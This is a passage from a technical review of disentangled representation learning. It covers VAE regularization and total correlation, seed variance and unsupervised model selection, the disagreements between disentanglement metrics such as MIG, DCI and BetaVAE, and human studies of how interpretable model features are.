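As regularization rose, total correlation generally fell in the samples, where the loss penalized it, but generally rose in the means, which are the numbers a person would read. The rise was large for β-VAE and β-TCVAE and smaller for FactorVAE. In many models, the means were far more dependent on one another than the samples were.

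Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, explained how this can happen. In their example, the mean of the first coordinate has variance 1 across images, and the mean of the second is always one tenth of the first. The means are perfectly correlated, so their total correlation is infinite. The encoder then adds noise with variance 0.01 to the first coordinate and variance 1 to the second. Because the second coordinate's samples are now almost pure noise, the correlation between the two sampled coordinates is only 0.1. Their total correlation is about 0.005 nats, so the penalty has very little left to reduce.

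Cheng and colleagues prove a general version for means that follow a bell curve. If the noise stays above some minimum, the total correlation of the samples stays below a fixed limit, even though the total correlation of the means can be arbitrarily high. This probably also explains why stronger regularization made things worse. Noise hides dependence among the means, so a network can satisfy a stronger penalty partly by adding noise.

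Their remedy, RTC-VAE, adds a penalty on the encoder's variance to keep samples close to the means, so that a low total correlation in one implies a low total correlation in the other. They keep the summed variance roughly between 0.01 and 0.04, because without noise the model would be an ordinary autoencoder. The means became much less dependent, but independent means can still be entangled, as the rotated coordinates in the theorem show. RTC-VAE therefore fixes only one of the reasons that penalizing total correlation can fail to produce a readable model.

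Trained VAEs commonly have nearly switched-off coordinates like the one in the example. Researchers call these coordinates passive and often discard them. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (2026) warns that discarding them is risky because they may still carry some information, and proposes using the entropy of a coordinate's means to decide whether it is passive. The faint activations in SoLU pose a similar problem.

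DIP-VAE-I was the exception. It penalizes covariance among the means, and total correlation in its means stayed low at every penalty strength, so it evidently helps to penalize the numbers that people will read. DIP-VAE-II, which penalizes covariance among the samples, produced uncorrelated means on Shapes3D and Cars3D but not on dSprites.

Still, the success of DIP-VAE-I is less impressive than it looks, because the test measured nearly the same thing that training penalized. The fitted bell curve captures only covariance, which DIP-VAE-I is trained to push towards zero. Two coordinates with zero covariance can still depend on each other nonlinearly. Mutual information also captures that dependence, and Locatello and colleagues found that it rose with regularization in DIP-VAE-I as well. They had expected this because the method also pushes the variance of every mean coordinate towards 1,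 which stops coordinates from switching off.

### How much depended on the random seed

Locatello and colleagues next asked what determined a model's disentanglement score. For each score and data set, they used a regression to predict the score from the method alone, which explained 37% of the variance on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. In many cases a lucky run at a bad strength scored higher than an unlucky run at a good one.

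The averages conceal large differences between data sets. The table gives the share of variance for each, averaged over the six scores.

| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
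| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |

The choice of method mattered most on SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites. On Scream-dSprites, this may be partly because AnnealedVAE did badly. No method was consistently best across data sets and scores. The percentages depend on the range of strengths that Locatello and colleagues chose, and a wider range would have made strength look more important.

Variation between seeds would do little harm if someone could recognize the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried four quantities that need no labels: reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective and total correlation. None of them consistently predicted the disentanglement scores, which is a practical example of underdetermination.

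They also tested whether researchers could find good settings on a data set with labels and reuse them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked a seed, a score and a data set at random and found the method and strength with the highest score. They then compared that choice with a randomly chosen model, using a new seed. A useless rule would win about half the time, or slightly more because ties counted as wins. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with over 14,000 models and added real images of a robot arm and a seventh score.

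| Settings reused on | 2019 study | 2020 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, same data set | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different score, same data set | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same score, different data set | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different score, different data set | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Even in the easiest case, a random model beat one with the chosen settings about one time in five, because a model with good settings can still get a bad random seed. When both the score and the data set changed, the chosen settings were barely better than random ones. Good settings transferred well only between dSprites and its coloured variant. These results matter for anyone who tunes a method on data with known factors and hopes it will work on data whose factors are unknown.

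The 2020 numbers are close to those of 2019, but the 2020 study is not an independent replication, because the same group ran both studies with the same methods and largely the same data sets.

### Were the better-scoring models more useful?

One argument for disentanglement is that later tasks should need fewer labelled examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the true factors from each model's means, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled pictures. They divided the accuracy with 100 labels by the accuracy with 10,000. A ratio near 1 means that a classifier is almost as accurate with 100 labels as with 10,000.

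Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably correlate with a higher ratio. On Shapes3D, however, two of the scores did correlate with better efficiency for one type of classifier. The ratio is also an imperfect measure. Some AnnealedVAE models did well on it only because their accuracy was poor with both 100 and 10,000 labels.

Accuracy rose with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites variants, and to some extent on Shapes3D, but the link was weak or absent on other data sets such as Cars3D. Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether disentanglement caused the improvement. Some scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains, and more information would help a classifier regardless of how the network arranged it.

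"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" warns against reading too much into its negative result on usefulness. The models did not disentangle reliably, so models trained with some supervision might have done better. The study also measured usefulness only by how well the factors could be predicted, and did not test whether disentanglement makes a model fairer or easier for people to interpret.

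The 2020 extension is more positive about tasks that depend on how a network stores information. Locatello and colleagues cite evidence that disentanglement can limit the influence of a sensitive variable on a prediction, even when that variable is unobserved, and "compelling evidence" that it reduces the data needed for abstract visual reasoning. So the original result is evidence against the claim that disentanglement improves data efficiency in general, but it doesn't show that disentanglement is useless.

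The study lists other limits. All the data were images, mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values were evenly distributed. The study tested only one convolutional architecture and varied only the method, its strength and the seed. It also reimplemented all the methods and scores from scratch, sometimes departing from the original settings. For example, it trained β-TCVAE on batches of 64 images instead of 2,048. Some method might have done better with more careful tuning, although anyone tuning it without labels would have faced the same problem of recognizing a good run.

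### Why some runs succeeded anyway

Many runs reached good scores without labels, even though the ideal VAE objective does not favour any rotation of the coordinates over another. A rotation chosen at random would rarely line up with the true factors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain these scores.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the success to a simplification in the encoder. A standard VAE adds noise to each coordinate independently, though a more general encoder could add correlated noise. They assume designers chose independent noise because it makes the calculations easier. The choice also happens to break the symmetry between rotations, which is the accident in the title.

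Their worked example has a decoder that turns two coordinates into three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y)$$

Noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$ in the first coordinate adds an average squared error of $(4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 = 50\sigma_x^2$. Noise in the second adds only $3\sigma_y^2$. The encoder would like both noise levels to be tiny, but the KL term makes precision expensive. Suppose it allows a fixed budget, so that $\sigma_x\sigma_y = 1$. The best split puts more precision on $x$ and leaves an error of

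$$50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2 = 2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3} \approx 24.5$$

If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation, the outputs without noise are exactly the same as before. But the two coordinates now matter about equally, with weights of 30.5 and 22.5 instead of 50 and 3. The lowest possible error is now $2\sqrt{30.5 \cdot 22.5} \approx 52.4$, more than twice what it was before the rotation. Training therefore favours coordinates with very unequal effects on the picture.

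Principal component analysis (PCA) has a similar bias. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, under a simplified version of the VAE loss, small changes in different coordinates of an optimal model move the picture in perpendicular directions. The proof assumes that every coordinate is either precise or switched off. The corresponding approximation to the KL term held in their models for at least 90% of training.

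They tested the explanation by giving a β-VAE an encoder that could produce correlated noise, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites, the ordinary β-VAE scored 0.33 for disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered version scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder with no noise. The directions in which its coordinates moved the picture were also much further from perpendicular. Since both versions of the β-VAE kept the KL penalty, this is strong evidence that the independent noise produces the disentanglement. It isn't evidence that β-VAE disentangles well, because 0.33 is a low score and it varied widely between runs.

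### Removing the lucky match

A preference for principal components helps only if those components match the factors people care about, as they often do in pictures of sprites. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) asked what would happen if the components no longer matched the factors but the factors stayed the same.

They trained β-VAEs with many seeds and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled. They then trained a network to add a faint pattern to each picture, using the picture's true factors. The pattern made the pictures easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel could change by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. Finally, they trained new models on the altered pictures and, as a control, others on pictures with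 random noise of the same maximum size.

The table shows mutual information gap (MIG) scores averaged over ten seeds. MIG is high when one coordinate is much more informative about a factor than any other coordinate.

| Method | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Random noise | dSprites: original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
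| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On Shapes3D, the designed pattern lowered β-VAE's score almost to that of a plain autoencoder, which scored 0.06, while random noise did not lower it. The dSprites results are less clear, because random noise also lowered most scores and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that dSprites pictures vary so little that noise hides the weaker factors, such as orientation.

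The last two rows are the most informative. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which is not a VAE, learns from the order of observations in time. Its scores barely changed, so the altered pictures still contained what a method needs to find the factors. SlowVAE also uses time and has a proof that its factors are identifiable, yet its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Despite the proof, the trained model evidently relied on the same lucky match as the other VAEs.

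Stronger regularization recovered some of the lost performance, but mainly once models had switched off so many coordinates that they could no longer represent every factor. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that seeds mattered so much in the larger study because training can settle into either an aligned or a misaligned set of coordinates. Their pattern makes the misaligned set more likely.

Zietlow and colleagues designed the pattern to cause failure, so the size of the drop may not be typical of real-world data. But real-world data aren't arranged to suit a VAE either. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether such data reliably have the convenient structure, and high scores on dSprites and Shapes3D don't show that they do.

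### Choosing models by agreement between runs

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) gives the most direct answer to the problem of choosing a model. Its method builds on Rolínek and colleagues' result. If a VAE tends toward one particular set of directions, successful runs should all find the same coordinates, apart from order and sign. Entangled runs should disagree, because they can be rotated in many different ways. A model that closely matches models from other runs is therefore more likely to be disentangled.

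Duan and colleagues' method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), scores models without labels. For each setting, it trains models with many seeds and compares them in pairs, checking how well each active coordinate in one model corresponds to a single coordinate in the other, ignoring order and sign. A model's score is the median of its comparisons. They applied UDR to 5,400 models on three data sets. For dSprites and Shapes3D, they used the models that Locatello and colleagues had already trained.

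UDR's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with those from four scores that do use labels, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The average was 0.60 when models were compared across all settings instead of only within one. The four labelled scores had a correlation of only 0.67 with one another, so UDR came close to the level of agreement that could be expected. UDR also had a correlation of 0.8 with a measure of fairness, compared with an average of 0.72 for the labelled scores. Its correlation with how quickly a reinforcement learning agent learned its task was 0.56.

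UDR improves on the four label-free quantities that had failed in the earlier study, and it qualifies the claim that nobody can recognize good models without labels. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that UDR may help select stable settings, but they still called unsupervised model selection unsolved.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in UDR. It cannot detect a single disentangled model among entangled ones, because no other model has learned a similar representation. It does not penalize a model for leaving out factors, and models that learn only some of them often rank higher than models that learn them all. It also assumes that entangled models differ from one another, which may not hold outside this family of VAEs.

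That assumption could fail even within the family. Duan and colleagues expect VAEs to converge on the same disentangled solution for a "non-adversarial" data set. On pictures like those Zietlow and colleagues altered, many runs might converge on the same entangled solution, and UDR would then rank it highly. Correlated factors could cause the same problem in unaltered pictures, since Träuble and colleagues found that they bias models towards one particular kind of entanglement. Agreement between runs shows that training consistently leads to the same coordinates, but checking whether those are the right ones takes some outside information about the factors.

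Most later methods have supplied such information, either as a few labels or as pairs of related pictures. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) reports that models trained on pairs were also useful for abstract visual reasoning, fairness and generalization to new conditions. These results make disentanglement look much more achievable than it did in 2019, provided someone knows enough about the factors to label a few pictures or collect suitable pairs.

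## Do disentanglement scores agree with one another, or with what people understand?

The evidence that unsupervised training is unreliable, and that a few labels or paired pictures help, comes mostly from disentanglement scores. Several of these scores are in common use, and the same representation can score high on one and low on another. They can also be computed without anyone interpreting what a coordinate represents.

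### What each score rewards

The BetaVAE score is the accuracy of the classifier in Higgins and colleagues' test. Locatello and colleagues drew 64 pairs of pictures that share one factor and averaged the absolute difference between the two codes in each coordinate. A linear classifier then tries to identify the shared factor from these averages. Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to stop the classifier from working by elimination. One factor is held fixed across 64 pictures, and the guess depends only on the coordinate that varies least, relative to how much it normally varies.

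The other scores measure how strongly each coordinate is related to each factor. Let $z_j$ be one of $d$ coordinates and $v_k$ one of $K$ factors. The mutual information gap (MIG) is

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k} I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, and $j_k$ is the coordinate most informative about factor $k$. The entropy $H(v_k)$ is the information needed to specify the factor completely, so a gap of 1 means one coordinate gives all the information about the factor and the others give none. SAP (separated attribute predictability) is a similar gap between the best two coordinates, but it uses the accuracy of a simple prediction from each coordinate instead of mutual information. The Modularity score compares each coordinate's mutual information with its main factor to its mutual information with the other factors.

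DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which Eastwood and Williams proposed to report as three separate numbers. Someone computing DCI trains a predictor of each factor from all the coordinates and records how important each coordinate was, $R_{jk}$. Disentanglement depends on how a coordinate's importance is spread over the factors, and completeness on how a factor's importance is spread over the coordinates:

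$$D_j = 1+\sum_{k} p_{jk}\log_K p_{jk},\quad p_{jk}=\frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{k'}R_{jk'}} \qquad\qquad C_k = 1+\sum_{j} q_{jk}\log_d q_{jk},\quad q_{jk}=\frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}R_{j'k}}$$

The overall disentanglement score averages the $D_j$, giving more weight to coordinates with more total importance. Completeness is the plain average of the $C_k$, and informativeness is how accurately the predictors recover the factors.

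Suppose a square's position and size vary independently, and a network copies position exactly into coordinates 1 and 2 and size exactly into coordinates 3 and 4. Two coordinates reveal everything about position, so the gap between the best and the second best is zero. The same goes for size, and MIG is 0. But each coordinate matters for only one factor, so every $D_j$ is 1 and DCI disentanglement is 1. If the predictor splits importance equally between the two copies, each factor has importances of ½, ½, 0 and 0, and completeness is

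$$C_k = 1 + 2\cdot\tfrac12\log_4\tfrac12 = 0.5$$

MIG can also be high when DCI disentanglement is low. Suppose position and size each take the values 0 to 3. One coordinate stores four times the position plus the size, so a value of 9 means position 2 and size 1, and a second coordinate is blank. MIG is 1 because the first coordinate fully determines both factors and the second contains no information about either. But DCI disentanglement is 0 because the first coordinate is equally important for both factors.

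| How the network stores position and size | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each copied into two of four coordinates | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both packed into one of two coordinates | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two coordinates, rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MIG rewards one coordinate per factor, while DCI disentanglement rewards one factor per coordinate. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) sorts the scores this way, grouping SAP with MIG, and BetaVAE and FactorVAE with DCI disentanglement. The Modularity score also belongs with DCI disentanglement. If "disentangled" means that each coordinate responds to a single factor, the copied representation is disentangled and its MIG of 0 is misleading.

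Spreading a factor over several coordinates can be sensible. An angle stored as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, but its sine and cosine change smoothly. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) scored a representation that stored four angles as sines and cosines. MIG was 0, but DCI disentanglement was 1.0 when the predictor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

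The choice of predictor also affects the score. When Carbonneau and colleagues copied each of four factors into two coordinates, completeness was 0.7 with a random forest, close to the exact value of 0.67 for eight coordinates. With lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, completeness was 1.0, the maximum, because lasso had dropped one of each pair of copies. Two researchers could therefore report different "DCI completeness" scores for the same representation.

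### Agreement depends on the data and the models

Locatello and colleagues compared how the scores ranked their trained models. On dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* variants, the rankings from all the scores except Modularity correlated strongly with one another. On the other data sets, they correlated only mildly. The closest pairs were BetaVAE and FactorVAE, and MIG and DCI disentanglement.

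MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed surprisingly well, given that they can give opposite scores. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest that the number of coordinates may explain this. If a network has exactly as many coordinates as factors, represents every factor, and gives each coordinate only one factor, then each factor has only one coordinate, because none are left over for copies. Locatello and colleagues' networks had ten coordinates for a handful of factors, which left some room for copies, but the training penalties discouraged the networks from using spare coordinates.

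Carbonneau and colleagues varied the model settings much more. They trained β-VAEs with six values of $\beta$, from 0.001 to 100, and six sizes of representation, from 2 to 64 coordinates, and ranked the 36 models by each score on Cars3D and SmallNORB. Some scores agreed, but many correlations were weak and some were negative, even between scores meant to measure the same property. Two researchers tuning the same method on different scores could therefore have chosen different models.

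Sepliarskaia and colleagues, however, report strong correlations between all the scores they compared on both Cars3D and dSprites. The range of models probably accounts for much of the difference. If so, we can't use agreement between scores on similar models to predict whether the scores will still agree once training or a designer can change the size of the representation.

### Scores for representations with known flaws

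Disentanglement scores are hard to test on trained networks because nobody knows exactly how the networks store the factors. In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) wrote the functions from factors to coordinates themselves instead of training a network. The table shows the results for five of these functions.

| Representation | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | DCI informativeness |
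|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Entangled | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Separate but nonlinear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The rotated representation has nearly the highest possible BetaVAE score and a very low MIG. To see how this can happen, suppose we rotate two independent Gaussian factors, position and size, by 30 degrees. Pairs with the same position differ only in size, and their average absolute differences are 0.56 in one coordinate and 0.98 in the other. For pairs with the same size, the two numbers swap. BetaVAE's linear classifier can easily tell these patterns apart, so it identifies the shared factor almost every time and the score is high, even though both coordinates depend on both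 factors. The classifier would have to guess only near 45 degrees, where the two numbers are about equal.

The FactorVAE score was low for Zhang and Sugiyama's rotation, but it can also reward heavy mixing. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed three coordinates from three independent Gaussian factors:

$$z_1 = 0.5v_1+0.4v_2+0.5v_3,\quad z_2 = 0.4v_1+0.5v_2+0.5v_3,\quad z_3 = 0.4v_1+0.4v_2+0.6v_3$$

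The FactorVAE score is 1 even though every coordinate responds to every factor. Holding $v_1$ fixed removes 38% of the variance of $z_1$ and about 24% of the variance of the other two, so $z_1$ varies least and correctly identifies $v_1$, and the same works for the other factors. To get a score of 1, each factor only has to affect one coordinate slightly more than the rest, which is a far weaker condition than affecting that coordinate alone.

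Sepliarskaia and colleagues checked whether each score is high for every representation with the property it is meant to reflect, and low for every representation without it. Only MIG passed both tests. SAP failed because it relies on linear prediction. It was only 0.32 for a representation that kept two factors perfectly separate, with each coordinate equal to the fifteenth power of its own factor, but 0.98 for one with an extra coordinate that mixed both factors nonlinearly.

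Their case against DCI disentanglement is weaker. In one example, each of 11 coordinates has 80% of its importance for its own factor and 2% for each of the other ten, and the score is 0.6. They consider this too low, but those coordinates do respond to every factor, and how much that should lower the score is a matter of judgement. In another, the score is 0.957 although the network barely captures one of the two factors. DCI has a separate informativeness score to catch that problem, so the example is mainly a reason not to report disentanglement alone. MIG passes their tests, but it measures only whether a single coordinate captures each factor, so it would still give a perfect score to the packed coordinate.

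Carbonneau and colleagues found other faults by varying one property at a time. When the coordinates were pure noise, DCI disentanglement and completeness computed with lasso were both above 0.3, because lasso kept a few chance relationships and set the rest to zero. The Modularity score fell when they measured fewer of the eight factors, even though the representation was perfect and didn't change, because the score can't discard coordinates that represent unmeasured factors. This would be a common problem with real data, where nobody can list every factor.

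*Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Do and Tran, 2019) points out a related problem for DCI. A coordinate can capture all of one listed factor and none of the others, while also responding to something not on the list. It would get perfect scores, but a person who read it as the listed factor alone would sometimes be wrong.

### Rankings change when representations grow

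*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) compares small VAEs with BYOL, a method that trains a network to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same picture. BYOL's codes had 1,000 coordinates and the VAEs' had 10. These are some of the results on SmallNORB, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | DCI disentanglement | MIG | SAP |
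|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| BYOL | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Among nine methods, BYOL came first on BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI disentanglement, and second from last on MIG and SAP. One reason to expect this is that MIG and SAP measure the gap between the two coordinates most informative about a factor, and that gap is tiny when the factor is spread over hundreds of coordinates. If 500 coordinates copied one factor and 500 copied another, both scores would be 0. But this doesn't fully explain BYOL's low scores, because the researchers compressed its codes to ten principal components before computing MIG and SAP. The compression may have mixed factors that had been separate.

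An untrained network outscoring a trained one is clearer evidence of a problem. On dSprites, a network with 1,000 coordinates and random weights scored 0.83 on BetaVAE, 0.61 on FactorVAE and 0.20 on DCI disentanglement, while a trained DIP-VAE-II with ten coordinates scored 0.82, 0.59 and 0.12. The first two differences are small, but the untrained network had learned nothing and should have scored much lower. With 1,000 coordinates to choose from, a classifier is likely to find some that happen to respond a little more to one factor than to the others.

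DCI disentanglement scores can also be misleadingly high for large representations, because the decision trees that estimate importance tend to use only a few coordinates. Suppose that, out of 1,000 coordinates, one stores the first factor, another stores the second, and the other 998 store the average of the two. If the trees use only two coordinates for each factor, the score is close to 1 even though nearly every coordinate is entangled.

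The same study proposes MED, which applies the DCI disentanglement formula to mutual information instead of importance from a trained predictor. Locatello and colleagues had already tried a similar combination in their 2020 extension. MED gave the untrained network 0.04 and the trained one 0.15, so it at least ranked them correctly. The evidence that MED matches human judgement is weaker, because it comes from the researchers' own inspection of pictures from a few VAEs. In that inspection, VAEs with higher MED had more single-factor coordinates.

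### Can people control a model through its coordinates?

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, let people control a model's coordinates with sliders. Participants saw a picture generated by the model and a target picture, and moved the sliders until the two matched closely enough. Anyone could solve this by trial and error, but someone who understood the sliders should succeed more often and more quickly.

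The experiment used dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line and a wave. On each data set, it compared three models with five coordinates: a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a "ground-truth" model whose coordinates were the true factors. Fifteen people per data set tried all three models in random order, and could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

| Data and model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
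|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites: VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites: ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines: autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines: VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines: ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

Both scores ranked the three models in the same order as the people did, and the difference between the autoencoder and the ground truth was large and statistically significant. This is evidence in favour of the scores, but it comes from three very different models per data set, so it doesn't show that a small rise in MIG, such as from 0.20 to 0.25, makes a model easier to use.

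The VAE results suggest that small differences in score may mean little. Both VAEs had a DCI disentanglement of 0.40, yet people found the Sinelines VAE about as easy to understand as the true factors and the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder. The two VAEs mixed their factors differently. On Sinelines, one slider controlled the line's slope and another its height, and the confusion was confined to the wave. On dSprites, two sliders moved the shape diagonally along curved paths, which confused a participant who talked through the task. Both VAEs had a very low MIG, but people still solved more than two-thirds as many questions with them as with the true factors.

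A test can involve people and still fail to measure what they understand. Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional test, in which participants looked at examples and judged whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, with one type of example, participants were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the ground truth. Participants who talked through the task said they had matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. The autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike that matching was trivial, while some true factors were hard to judge because a rotation near 0 degrees looks the same as one near 360.

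In the study's test on handwritten digits, which have no known list of factors, 105 people each controlled one model. With five coordinates, people solved 38% of questions with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 51% with InfoGAN (a method that trains a generator against a rival network), and 62% with β-TCVAE. They did best, at 73%, with a β-TCVAE that had learned the digit's identity from labels. Its advantage over the plain autoencoder in questions solved just missed the study's very strict significance threshold, which allowed for 435 tests, but its advantage in how close people stayed to the target while trying passed that threshold.

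Ross and colleagues consider whether some models are easy for people only because they can draw fewer different pictures. This may have helped β-TCVAE, which had the highest reconstruction error of these models. But the model trained with labels could reconstruct more pictures than β-TCVAE, and people still did better with it.

More coordinates made the models harder to understand. Ten people explored the digit models while thinking aloud, half with five coordinates and half with ten. The five-coordinate group rated their understanding of the label-trained model 3.6 out of 5, and the ten-coordinate group rated theirs 2.4. Completeness therefore has some practical value, because duplicate coordinates that are harmless to a computer give a person more sliders to learn. Ross and colleagues doubt that anyone could understand 100 coordinates at once unless only a few mattered at a time.

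### People judging the features of vision models

Large vision models have too many features to give each one a slider. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied six vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of patches. Two had learned from labelled pictures. The other four were general-purpose "foundation models". DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from pictures with text. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from all six models and tested between 500 and 1,300 features per model.

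Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic picture made to activate it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. Separate models scored how well each description fitted the pictures ("plausibility") and how similar different people's descriptions were ("agreement"). Colin and colleagues collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed the 13,400 from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks.

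| Model | Location (chance = 50) | Plausibility (chance = 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

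All four foundation models scored worse than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images, on all three measures of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on location and agreement, so their confidence was a poor measure of how well they understood its features.

Unlike the disentanglement scores, these human measures mostly agreed. Their correlations with one another were between 0.80 and 0.84, even though one task involved pointing and the other writing. But these correlations are based on only six models, which also weakens the headline finding that interpretability is unrelated to capability. None of the correlations with performance was significant, but those for classification and segmentation (labelling the regions of a picture) ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, so there may be a trade-off that six models are too few to detect.

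Colin and colleagues chose these tasks because people can raise their scores on an older test by elimination, without knowing what a unit responds to. In that test, people see pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new pictures will activate it strongly. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with nearly uninformative ones, chance was 50%, but people scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, partly by ruling out what the unit did not respond to. Subtracting these baselines reversed the ranking of the two networks. The BetaVAE score has much the same weakness.

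Even the new tasks measure only part of legibility. People predicted where a feature would be active, but Colin and colleagues did not test whether this helped people predict the model's decisions.

### When disagreement is harmless

A common defence of the scores is that they disagree because they measure different properties, all worth measuring. Carbonneau and colleagues take this view and recommend reporting each property separately, for each factor. Do and Tran likewise separate three properties of a coordinate: how informative it is, how little information it shares with the others, and whether it matches a concept people have defined. They stress that the first two don't guarantee the third.

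This defence works for the copied representation. MIG and DCI disentanglement each correctly measure a different property of it, so a researcher who knows which property matters can choose the right score. Copies won't harm a program that predicts size from the coordinates, though a person with limited patience might prefer fewer coordinates. Low scores for a rotated representation can be harmless for a similar reason. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a good score should be high when factors lie along separate directions, even if those directions don't match the coordinates. That is reasonable if someone can find the directions, but it doesn't help a person who reads one coordinate at a time.

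The defence fails when a score mismeasures the property it is meant to measure. The FactorVAE score can be perfect for a representation in which every coordinate responds to every factor, which nobody wants. The high scores for an untrained network aren't evidence of another useful property either. Such errors may matter little when researchers compare finished models that are similar in size and weren't trained on the score. Locatello and colleagues found good agreement on dSprites under roughly those conditions.

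Even when two scores differ for legitimate reasons, optimizing only one is dangerous because whatever it ignores can get worse. Training for MIG alone would permit the packed coordinate, training for DCI disentanglement alone would permit hundreds of copies, and training for the BetaVAE score alone would permit many rotations. A single score is therefore an unsafe target if training can reach a representation that satisfies the score but fails its purpose. Adding coordinates and discarding information are both easy ways to produce such a representation.

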